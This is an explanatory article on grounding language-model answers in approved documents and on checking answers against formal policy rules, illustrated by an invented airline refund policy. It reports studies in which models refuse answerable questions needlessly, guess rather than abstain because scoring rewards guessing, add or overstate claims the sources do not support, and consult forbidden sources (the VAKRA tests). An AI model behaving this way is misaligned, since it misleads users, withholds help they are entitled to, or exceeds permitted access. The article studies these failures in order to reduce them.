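# Grounding language models in approved documents, and how it differs from checking answers against policy rules

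## What it means to ground an answer and to check it against rules

Companies and public bodies use language models to answer questions about refunds, benefits, leave and law. People act on these answers, and a wrong one can cost the organisation money. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. An organisation can use grounding or rule checking to try to keep answers in line with what it has approved. In grounding, the organisation authorises a set of documents as the only basis for answers. Software searches this approved document set, and the model has to answer from what the search finds. In rule checking, someone first turns the policy into formal logic, and a program then tests whether a given answer follows from it.

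### Why a fluent model produces falsehoods

A language model is a program that, given some text, computes how likely each possible word, or fragment of a word, is to come next. It produces an answer by repeating that step. Developers first fit the model to a vast body of text (pretraining) and then train it further to follow instructions (post-training). Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters. These encode a good deal of factual knowledge, but nobody can look up or correct an individual fact in them.

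A plausible but false statement from a language model is usually called a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that statements in pretraining text are not labeled true or false. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times. But birthdays follow no pattern, and a model that has never seen the date in training will still produce one in the right format.

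Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turn this into a theorem. They compare writing text with the task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors, on a test where half the items are valid and half are random errors. A model's own probabilities can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of possible errors. Then

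$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_sort is its error rate at sorting, and V and E are the sets of valid and false statements. δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are overall, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So wherever a model would sort badly, it must also write falsehoods, even if its training text contained no errors. In a simplified setting, this implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

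An airline's refund deadline seems much more like a birthday than a spelling rule, because nothing about the language determines whether it is 30 days or 60. The airline may also change it after the model is trained.

The theorem covers pretrained models, and post-training could in principle fix the problem by teaching models to abstain when they lack the information to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, illustrate this. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older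 model therefore scores higher on accuracy, despite making almost three times as many errors.

### What retrieval adds

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method now known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: search a document collection for passages relevant to the question, and give them to the model along with the question. A passage is the piece of a document that the software indexes, retrieves and shows to the model. Their system drew on Wikipedia, and one version of it computed the probability of an answer y to a question x roughly as

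$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

where z runs over the few best-matching passages. Most assistants today simply paste the passages into the model's input, but the formula still shows the two places where things go wrong. The search can favour the wrong passage, which is the first factor, or the model can write something that the right passage does not support, which is the second.

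Grounding gives an organisation control over the material the model uses. Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the document index with a newer one updates the system's answers without retraining, and anyone can inspect the passages behind an answer. Retrieval also improved accuracy. Human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, one in each pair written with retrieval and one without, and found the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of cases and the other version more factual in 7.1%.

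On one set of questions, their system was still right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. That helps in a quiz, but it is a problem for an organisation that wants only approved answers. An airline's model, for example, can answer from its parameters without using the passages, and neither the customer nor the airline can trace where the answer came from. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also point out, in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that even with retrieval, the usual scoring favours guessing over abstaining whenever the search returns no clear answer.

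### Four properties of an answer

"Correct" is too loose a word for what organisations want from these systems. An answer can have any of four properties:

- It is true if it matches the facts.
- It is grounded if the passages supplied with the question support it, whether or not those passages are themselves true or complete.
- It is compliant if it agrees with the organisation's policy rules, given the facts of the case. A policy rule is a statement of what follows under which conditions, such as who is entitled to a refund.
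- It is relevant if it addresses the question.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gives an example of a claim that is true but not grounded. A user asks about the side effects of aspirin. The retrieved passage lists stomach irritation, bleeding, kidney problems at high doses and, rarely, allergic reactions. The model's answer repeats the first three and adds that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients. The addition is true, but nothing in the passage supports it, so three of the four claims are grounded. The addition is arguably irrelevant too, since preventing heart attacks is not a side effect. An answer can also be grounded but false if it faithfully follows a source that is wrong.

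People use "hallucination" inconsistently on this point. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells an automatic test of grounding. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* applies the word to any response that scores too low for grounding or relevance. A true sentence about heart attacks that the source doesn't support could then count as a hallucination, so "ungrounded" is the clearer word for it.

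Complying with a policy is also different from being supported by a passage in it, and from being true. A passage is only part of a policy, so it can support an answer that the policy as a whole rules out. And a policy can differ from the law. If a statute gives passengers more than the airline's own terms do, an answer can comply with those terms and still be false about what the airline owes.

### The two pipelines

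Grounding starts with search software finding passages relevant to the question. The model writes an answer from those passages, and a source check, usually a second model that gives a score, tests whether they support the answer. AWS's version gives separate scores for grounding and relevance, and the customer sets a threshold for each. If both thresholds are 0.7, the software blocks any response that scores below 0.7 on either.

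Rule checking starts with the policy, before anyone asks a question. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes the system that AWS sells for this. The system is neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks, such as language models, with formal logic. A language model translates the policy document into a policy model, a set of variables and formal rules that people can review and correct. After an assistant answers a question, language models translate the exchange into the same variables, with the facts of the case as premises and the answer as a claim. A solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can all be true together, then tests the claim against the rules.

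| Stage | Grounding | Rule checking |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Software splits and indexes the approved documents | A language model translates the policy into formal rules; people may review them |
| Question arrives | Search software returns passages | No step of its own |
| Answer | A language model writes it from the question and passages | A language model writes it, with or without passages |
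| Check | A second model scores how well the passages support the answer | Language models translate question and answer into premises and a claim |
| Decision | Fixed comparison of the score with a threshold | Solver tests whether the claim follows from rules and premises |

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example in which full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave. An employee writes that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and the assistant tells her she is eligible. Translation gives two premises (full-time is true, months of service equal 18) and one claim (eligible is true). To test whether the claim follows, a solver can combine the rule and the premises with the opposite of the claim, then look for values that make all of them true at once. No such values exist, because the rule and the premises together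 make her eligible, so the claim follows.

If the 18 months were six, the same rule would prove neither that the employee can take leave nor that they can't. The rule gives a sufficient condition for leave, and no rule excludes everyone who doesn't meet it. Most readers of a staff handbook would assume that exclusion, but a solver uses only what the formulas contain.

Both steps in the bottom row of the table are deterministic. The same score and threshold, or the same formulas, always give the same result. Search over a fixed index is normally repeatable too, even when a neural network computes the similarity between question and passage. The language-model steps are less repeatable. Commey notes that a model's output can vary between runs on identical input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how hardware rounds numbers and groups requests.

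The pipelines differ most in what they leave to a model's judgement. In a source check, a model makes the central decision of whether a passage supports a sentence, and the fixed step afterwards only compares numbers. In a rule check, models translate and the solver does the inference. AWS states that the solver's step is mathematically sound but that the translation before it may contain errors. Even a perfect proof is worth little if it uses the wrong variables or if the rules misstate the policy.

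Many organisations put the policy's wording into a model's input and tell the model to apply it, without a solver or formal rules. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) calls this policy-as-prompt and describes it as the dominant approach where a language model judges material against written criteria. It is closer to a source check than to a rule check because a model makes the whole judgement, with the policy taking the place of the retrieved passages.

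Neither pipeline tests truth directly. A source check assumes the passages are true, and a rule check assumes the premises are true. If the employee claims 18 months of service but has worked there for only eight, the solver will still prove her eligible. The rule check also doesn't test relevance. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* states that the check ignores text unrelated to the policy and cannot report that an answer is off-topic.

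### An invented airline policy

Four clauses from an imaginary airline's refund policy are enough to make most of these differences concrete.

- Clause A: no refund is due if the flight operated and the passenger did not travel.
- Clause B, in a later section of the document: a passenger denied boarding is entitled to a refund.
- Clause C: a passenger whose flight is delayed by five hours or more is entitled to a refund if he or she does not travel.
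- Clause D: the passenger must claim within 60 days of departure.

The airline means B and C as exceptions to A, and D as a limit on every claim, but none of the clauses states this. Real policies are often just as unclear. An and colleagues worked with Ryanair's refund policy, which opens with a broad statement much like clause A and lists the exceptions later. They were also unsure whether its clause on five-hour delays allowed a passenger who flew anyway to claim a refund. Clause C settles this by requiring that the passenger did not travel.

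An airline turns a passenger away at the gate, and the flight leaves without her. Ten days later she asks for her money back. Clause B entitles her to a refund, but her case also meets both conditions of clause A, since the flight operated and she did not travel. If the search returns only clause A, a model can tell her that no refund is due, and that answer is relevant, grounded in the passage and wrong under the policy. Translating the clauses into formal rules can also cause a problem. Written as two plain if-then statements, A and B make her both entitled and not entitled to a refund until someone writes the exception into A. A and C conflict in the same way for a passenger who went home during a six-hour delay if the flight eventually left.

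Clause D matters differently because it depends on a date that a customer may never mention. If the passenger turned away at the gate waits until day 61, clause B still seems to support a "yes", but the right answer is "no".

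## Choosing the approved documents and finding the right passage

To answer the passenger turned away at the gate, a model needs three of the airline's clauses: the general rule in A, the exception in B and the deadline in D. Each clause has to pass through several steps before the model sees it, and later steps rarely recover a clause that an earlier one dropped.

### From approval to the index

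Somebody first has to decide which documents the model may use. An airline's shared drive might hold the current refund policy, last year's version, a draft of next year's, a marketing page that paraphrases the policy and private notes for call-centre staff. Search software treats all of these as text about refunds. So the airline needs a named person to approve each document, and nobody else should be able to add one. This also makes it harder for an attacker to plant a document.

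Each document should get a version number, the dates it applies from and to, and a list of who may read it when it is added to the index. It shouldn't be deleted automatically when its end date passes. Suppose the airline cuts the deadline in clause D from 60 days to 30 for tickets bought on or after 1 March. A passenger who bought a ticket in February still has 60 days, so both versions have to stay in the index for a while, and the search has to select the right one by date of purchase.

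The software should also filter by access rights, removing whatever the user may not read before it ranks anything. If it filters only after cutting the results to the top few, the staff notes may already have pushed out a clause that the passenger was allowed to see.

Software then splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long. Short passages allow more precise matches and take up less of the model's input, but any cut can separate a rule from its exception, leaving a passage that begins "This does not apply to passengers denied boarding" without the text that "this" refers to. Overlapping neighbouring passages and storing the section heading with each one both help, but neither puts two clauses that are twelve pages apart in the same passage. The software also has to copy the document's dates and access list onto every passage, because the later steps use only the passages.

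### Keyword search and embedding search

An index for keyword search records which passages contain each word. The standard way to rank them is a formula called BM25, which gives passage p the following score for question q:

$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t \in q} \ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words t of the question. N is the number of passages and n_t the number that contain t, so the logarithm gives rare words more weight. The fraction grows with f_t, the number of times t occurs in the passage, but levels off, so ten occurrences of a word add less than ten times as much to the score as one. It also shrinks when the passage length |p| exceeds the average length L. The constant k₁ controls the leveling off and b controls the effect of length. They are commonly set to 1.2 and 0.75.

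Suppose the passenger writes, "I was bumped from my flight. Can I get my money back?", and each of the airline's four clauses is a separate passage. The only word the question shares with any of them is "flight", which appears in A and C. Clause B uses the terms "denied boarding" and "refund", so it scores zero on shared words.

Embedding search deals with this problem. A neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the question, and the software ranks passages by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, u and v:

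$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question be (1, 2), clause A be (3, 1) and clause B be (2, 3). For clause B, the numerator is 1×2 + 2×3 = 8 and the denominator is √5 × √13 ≈ 8.06, so the cosine is about 0.99. For clause A, the cosine is 5 / (√5 × √10) ≈ 0.71. Clause B therefore ranks well above clause A, even though B shares no words with the question.

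Many systems run both searches and merge the results. They can't simply add the scores, because a cosine never exceeds 1 and a BM25 score has no fixed upper limit. Reciprocal-rank fusion uses only each passage's rank in each list. A passage gets a score of 1/(60 + rank) from each list it appears in, where 60 is a customary constant, and the software adds these scores.

| Clause | BM25 score (rank) | Invented embedding | Cosine (rank) | Fused score |
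|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no refund if the flight operated | 0.69 (1) | (3, 1) | 0.71 (3) | 0.03227 |
| B: refund if denied boarding | 0 (none) | (2, 3) | 0.99 (1) | 0.01639 |
| C: refund after a five-hour delay | 0.54 (2) | (3, 2) | 0.87 (2) | 0.03226 |
| D: claim within 60 days | 0 (none) | (2, 0) | 0.45 (4) | 0.01563 |

The fused list ranks A and C above B, the clause that decides the case, because fusion favors passages that both searches find. With a constant of 60, a passage ranked 61st in both lists scores higher than one ranked first in a single list. This is sensible when the two searches make different mistakes, but it lowers the rank of a clause whose wording differs from the customer's.

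A reranker, a slower model that scores how well a question and a candidate passage match, can correct the order of the results. Because it reads the two together, it can connect "bumped" with "denied boarding". It is too slow to run on a whole collection, so it usually runs on only the best few dozen candidates, and it can't restore a passage that both searches missed. Finally, the software puts the top few results into the language model's input. A relevance score doesn't measure whether a source is authoritative or stale. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) includes that decision in this last stage, which it calls context assembly.

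### The limits of embedding search

A single embedding per passage can support only so many different sets of results. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a bound on this. Take n passages with embeddings of d numbers each, all scaled to length 1. Suppose that for every possible set of k passages some question should return exactly that set, with each wanted passage scoring at least 2γ above every unwanted one. Then

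$$\binom{n}{k}\;\leq\;\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

The left side counts the possible result sets. The proof shows that questions with different result sets must have embeddings at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around those embeddings don't overlap, and only a limited number of them fit in the available space. With γ = 0.1 and a million passages, being able to return any pair requires at least 12 numbers per embedding, and being able to return any set of 1,000 requires at least 3,296. Most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000 numbers per embedding.

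An airline with a few hundred passages, of which the model sees five, is far from that bound. Existing models' poor results on an easy task are more worrying for the airline. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short texts about invented people and the things they like, with 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with exactly two correct texts. The leading embedding models of 2025 struggled to get 20% of the correct texts into their top 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. On a version with only 46 texts, the best embedding model put fewer than 60% of the correct texts in its top two. The bound can't explain that failure, since embeddings of 12 numbers can solve the small version when an optimiser fits them directly to the test questions. Further training on similar examples barely helped.

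The questions are hard because answering them requires combining texts that otherwise have little in common. The same is true of policy questions, where a deadline and a denied-boarding rule are related only because both apply to one passenger's case.

Keyword search isn't a safe replacement. When Weller and colleagues swapped the liked things in the 46 texts for synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the score of BM25, a keyword search method, fell by more than 89%, while one embedding model's score fell by 38.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly on the original 46 texts when it received all the texts and questions at once. This suggests skipping the search for a refund policy of a few pages and giving the model the whole document. This approach is less attractive for longer documents because, as Bousetouane notes, models can do worse when the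 relevant information is in the middle of a long input.

### Why rules are hard to retrieve

A quiz question usually needs one passage, but a question about a policy often needs several. Suppose a search finds each of clauses A, B and D 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then finds all three in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of cases, so more than a quarter of answers start from an incomplete set of rules. To find all three 95% of the time, it would have to find each one about 98.3% of the time.

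Treating the misses as independent is a simplification, but it matters less than unequal rates of finding each clause. The share of answers with the full set of clauses would be 70% if search never missed two at once, and 90% if it always missed all three together. If search finds the general rule nearly always but the exception only 60% of the time, no more than 60% of answers can have the full set.

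Exceptions tend to be hard to find. The general rule is typically at the front of the document, in the words that customers use. An exception may be in a distant section on overbooking or in a list of definitions, and its passage may not mention refunds. Clause D is even harder to find because nothing in the question resembles it, and it came last in the worked example. The airline can make these clauses easier to find by repeating the exceptions and the deadline next to the general rule, or by linking the clauses so that retrieving A also brings in B and D. Both require someone who knows how the clauses relate to each other.

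Common measures of search quality can hide the loss. In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) present AuditKIT, a software library for testing language models and the systems built on them. In one demonstration, they compared BM25 with TF-IDF, an older keyword formula, on six questions that each needed two paragraphs out of ten. Both formulas put at least one needed paragraph in the top three for five of the six questions, so their hit rates were equal. But BM25 found nine of the twelve needed paragraphs and TF-IDF found seven. BM25 found both paragraphs for four questions, and TF-IDF did so for two. Six questions are too few to rank the formulas, but the example shows why an organisation whose answers depend on exceptions should count how often a search finds every passage needed.

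### Out-of-date and conflicting versions

In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) studied what happens when the right passage is an earlier version of the one in force. French tax law suits the purpose because it changes every year. The standard corporate tax rate in article 219 of the tax code was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. All of these rates appear in "article 219", so the article number doesn't identify the version. Similarity of meaning doesn't identify it either, because successive versions often differ by a single number and have almost the same embeddings. The team collected 32,436 versions of tax articles, each with a start and end date, including some that take effect in future years.

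They then asked eleven models 209 questions about amounts on particular dates, and counted an answer as correct only if it gave both the right article and the right amount.

| What the models had | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No documents | 3.0% |
| Search over current versions only | 2.7% |
| Search over all versions, using the date in the question | 98.3% |
| The same, with the correct article supplied | 99.1% |

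Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that no model could answer from memory in four attempts, and for all but one of them, the current text lacks the right amount. Searching current law was therefore almost bound to fail, as they acknowledge, so the 2.7% doesn't estimate how often ordinary legal assistants fail. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that models do very well on such questions once the index keeps old versions and the search uses the date. However, it helped that 175 of the 209 questions named the article, which a lawyer might do, but an airline passenger won't cite clause D when asking a question.

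An answer can also use information from the wrong period when the search returns the right document along with a newer one. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) describes such a case in a system that answers questions about company filings with the US financial regulator. The question was about fiscal year 2025, but the retrieved passages also covered later export controls, and the answer relied on those later events. The fix was a rule to prefer passages from the period in the question and send the case for review if later events would change the answer. The same rule would suit the February ticket, where both versions of clause D are genuine airline policy but only one applies.

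A wrong answer often can't be traced to the document that caused it, as Feng (2026) shows in *GT-FENG*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 41% of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's July 2025 income limit for parents on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. This wrong answer matches both Iowa's current limit and two earlier Oklahoma figures, so the number alone isn't enough to tell whether the model confused two states or two years. When Feng compared nine models' wrong Medicaid answers with other states' limits, 58.6% seemed to come only from other states. That share fell to 33.1% once the comparison included the asked state's own records. An organisation that wants to trace its errors should therefore log which passages, in which versions, the model was given for each answer.

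### Near-identical records

Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports a test by the AI company Seekr that separates search failures from failures that occur after the search. Seekr asked two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, which look similar from year to year, as contract revisions and policy updates do.

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
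|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search over all statements (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

When the similar statements were added, Llama answered eight fewer of the 80 questions correctly and Qwen four fewer, even though both models still had the right statement. The drop of four could be partly chance. The drop in the last row is far larger, and Seekr attributes most of it to the search picking the wrong record. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may well be better at using the statement from the right year when they have it. But a better model can't use a statement that the search didn't return, so filtering by year before the search ranks anything would probably help more than changing the model.

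### Checks that need no model

Ordinary software can test for several of these failures. AuditKIT includes seven such checks, which compare a dated snapshot of the document collection with a log of what the system retrieved and a description of the case, including the user's identity and the date of the decision. One check fails if any retrieved document was no longer current on that date, and another fails if the user had no right to see one of them. A third compares the results with a list of the passages that would be enough to answer the question. For the passenger at the gate, that list would be A, B and D, and retrieving only two of them would not count as complete. A related check tests whether all the listed passages were still in the model's input after the final cut. If the log lacks the information a check needs, the result is "unknown" rather than a pass or a failure.

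The date and access checks need only good metadata, so an organisation could run them on every live question. The completeness check needs a person to list the right passages in advance, which limits it to test questions. The date check also needs the right date, which for the February ticket is the day of purchase. If today's date were entered instead, the check would reject the version of clause D that applies. Arora and colleagues report no results for the date or access checks, so it isn't known how often real assistants would fail them.

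A similar check can cover which sources a system is allowed to use. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are models that choose for themselves which databases and document collections to query. Some tasks come with a plain-English policy on which sources are permitted. Software checks the record of the agent's queries and fails any run that used a forbidden source, even if the final answer is right.

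The agents did badly when the policy changed the right answer. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the eleven models, succeeded on 40.7% of tasks where the policy made no difference to the answer and on 4.9% where it did. Across all the models, success on tasks where it did ranged from 2.4% to 17.1%. These scores also count wrong answers and failed queries, so they don't show how often a model consulted a forbidden source. They are still low enough that an airline shouldn't rely on telling a model not to use the staff notes. Search software that never returns those notes to a passenger is much safer.

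## Keeping the model's answer inside the retrieved passages

Even when the search has retrieved the right clauses, A, B and D, for the passenger turned away at the gate, the model can still answer that the airline will pay for her taxi home, because other airlines' policies in its training text offer something similar. In order from weakest to strictest, an organisation can instruct the model to use only the passages, train it to do so, require a citation for every claim, or limit it to selecting quotations. All four methods also depend on the model abstaining when the passages don't settle the question, and getting it to do so is a large part of the difficulty.

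### Source-only instructions

*SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nunepalli, 2026) gives a typical instruction: "Use ONLY the information in CONTEXT to answer the QUESTION." The prompt also tells the model to reply "I don't know" if the answer isn't there. The paper's permissive version just asks the model to answer using the context.

An instruction like this only adds text to the input. The model still computes each next word from the whole input and all of its parameters, and no setting turns off the parameters that encode facts about refunds while keeping those that encode English. The instruction makes words that the passages support more probable, which is often enough to keep the answer within them. But when the passages don't contain the answer, the most likely next words can still come from facts the model learned in training.

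*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures how much difference such an instruction makes. The test has 30 cases, each with a three-part question and reference material that covers one, two or all three parts. Partial material often suggests a wrong conclusion. In one case, it covers a health surcharge for visa applicants and gives family members the same healthcare entitlement as the main visa holder, but it doesn't state what paying the surcharge entitles them to. A model could easily answer "Healthcare is then free for all of you", which the material doesn't support.

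| Share of parts | Claude Haiku 4.5, no instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not covered, but the model made a claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered, but the model added an unsupported claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered, but the model didn't answer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The instruction nearly ended gap-filling, though it made the weaker model abstain needlessly slightly more often. The second row is probably too favourable, because the instructed models' rates of added claims rose to 17% and 19% when a stronger model judged the same answers. Most of these additions overstated the source. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", and a passage stating that many job sites prohibit bots became a flat "no". An airline's model could turn "refunds usually take seven days" into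 a promise of payment within a week. This kind of error is easy to miss because a customer who looked up the source would find a sentence that seems to match.

Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, tested 13 models on 600 questions from the company Yellow.ai's own benchmark, with passages supplied. The models answered 76% to 88% correctly and introduced unsupported information in 3% to 9% of answers. GPT-5 had the best overall results, with 88% correct, 3% unsupported and 9% abstentions. Even at 3%, an assistant that handles 10,000 questions a day would give 300 ungrounded answers daily. OpenAI's o4-mini abstained on 16% of questions, many of which Tripathi and colleagues thought it could easily have answered.

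### When training and the passage disagree

Using facts from training does little visible harm when they match the retrieved passages, because the passages still support the answer. When they differ, the model may contradict the passages. For example, Clause D gives passengers 60 days to claim, but the model may answer 30 if most airline policies in its training text give that limit.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) recounts how researchers changed their view of whether models answer from memory or from a passage that contradicts it. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models tended to answer from memory anyway. In 2024, Xie and colleagues attributed this to the crudeness of the swaps and found that models readily followed a contrary passage when it was coherent and convincing.

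This mostly suits organisations, which want their own policy to override whatever the model learned. But the model will often follow a wrong passage too. Setiawan tested three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and told them to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When the search results were on topic but lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of questions. Setiawan then replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, so that a passage about the singer Tami Lynn now named Anne Archer. The models answered 41.6% of these questions. They repeated the planted error in 63% of those answers and gave the right answer in only 3%.

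Setiawan counts every answer to an altered passage as a failure, but a model that repeats the planted name has followed its instructions and given a grounded answer. The fault is in the document set, so better prompting is the wrong remedy. The remaining third of the answers are more worrying for a grounding system because they matched neither the planted error nor the truth.

One of Setiawan's tests for bad passages asks the model the question again without any passages. If the model is confident and its two answers differ, the system abstains. This cut the share of altered questions that the system answered to 13.3%, but it also rejected many correct answers. The test would work against an airline, because the system would abstain where the approved policy differs from what the model learned, for instance on a deadline that changed last month.

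### Sufficient context

Before checking whether a model stays inside its retrieved passages, it helps to know whether they contain an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google, introduced a definition under which a context is sufficient if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. The context is everything the model receives along with the question, which here means the retrieved passages taken together.

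Context is sufficient when the retrieved passages settle the question without a guess. If someone asks which country Ali lives in and the passage says only that he lives in Paris, the context is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train to Marseille makes it sufficient. Software can apply this definition to live questions because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. However, passages can meet the definition and still be false.

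Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then used the labels to sort the results of several models on three sets of questions. The models abstained less often with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. When the context was insufficient, models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

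The models also answered correctly between 35% and 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to facts the models had learned in training. Others came from lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or from passages that supplied one of the facts needed while the model supplied the rest.

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would lose those right answers. So Joren and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts errors from the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate of its chance of being right. The system abstains when the combined score falls below a threshold. Among the questions it answered, the share answered correctly rose by 2% to 10%. An airline that wants only approved answers has little reason to allow answers from insufficient context, so it can abstain in all those cases and accept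 answering fewer questions.

Although a sufficiency test based on this definition can detect that an answer is missing, it can't be expected to detect a missing exception, which matters a great deal for policies. If the search returns only clause A for the passenger turned away at the gate, a rater would probably label the context sufficient, because clause A seems to settle her case and nothing in it indicates that clause B exists. Linking related clauses in the index handles missing exceptions better.

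### Nearly complete evidence

Abstaining is much harder for models when they have part of the information they need. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) shows this with questions that need two or more facts. To say what year the director of the film *Parasite* was born, a model needs one passage that names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another that gives his year of birth. If a passage about the film's awards replaces the second, both passages are about the film, but neither gives the year.

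Researchers told twelve models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and they refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence. Microsoft's Phi-4 answered the smallest share of questions with insufficient evidence, 40.0%, but refused 18.3% of those with sufficient evidence.

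Setiawan's models were of similar size and answered almost nothing when the evidence was missing. The results probably differ because Setiawan removed all the supporting passages, while many of the cases in Chen and colleagues' test kept some of them. A policy search that finds two clauses out of three also provides only part of the evidence. *CLADE* (2026) reports that models also answer when they should abstain if the passages are accurate but too general.

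Chen and colleagues prefer to test sufficiency before the model writes anything. Their scorer, RINSE, adds up three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model that reads them together rates them as sufficient. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same example, RINSE ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. A leading commercial model, asked directly about sufficiency, scored 78.4%. RINSE takes about 36.5 milliseconds per question, which is fast enough to run on every question. But it ranks roughly one pair in six incorrectly, which is too many for a system with no other safeguard.

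*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) uses logic to give another definition of sufficient context. A context is sufficient when the answer follows from the facts it states by rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". A program applies the rules repeatedly until they yield nothing new, then looks for the answer among the results. If it finds the answer, it returns the derivation and a set of passages that are all needed to derive it. Otherwise, it abstains and lists what is missing. An airline could use that list to ask a customer for a missing detail, such as the date of the flight.

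This works well for chains of facts like the director's birthday, if the program has extracted the facts and links correctly. It works less well for exceptions, because adding a fact under rules of this kind never removes a conclusion, and clause B has to overturn the conclusion from clause A.

### Measuring abstention

*RefusalBench* and *EnterpriseRAG* both test whether models abstain when the supplied material is defective. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started from two sets of 100 questions that leading models could answer from the passages supplied. They then had language models damage the question or the passages according to 176 recipes. The recipes produce six kinds of defect:

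- wording with several possible meanings
- contradictory facts
- missing information
- a false assumption in the question
- facts at the wrong level of detail
- a request for an opinion or prediction that facts can't settle

Each defect has three levels of severity. The mildest leaves the question answerable, so the benchmark can be used to detect needless refusals. Cases were included only if four models all approved them. The benchmark has 1,600 questions with one passage each and 1,506 with ten.

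Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models and variants, which could either answer or return a code for the defect. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy on single passages, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% on ten passages, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%.

These figures count a refusal as right only if the model also identifies the defect. That is a demanding standard, since a customer who gets "I can't answer that" for the wrong reason has at least not been misled. The reason does matter for what happens next, because a missing date calls for a question to the customer and a contradiction calls for someone to fix the documents. The plain error rates on single passages are easier to interpret:

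| Model | Refused an answerable question | Answered an unanswerable one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude models | 32–42% | about 11% |
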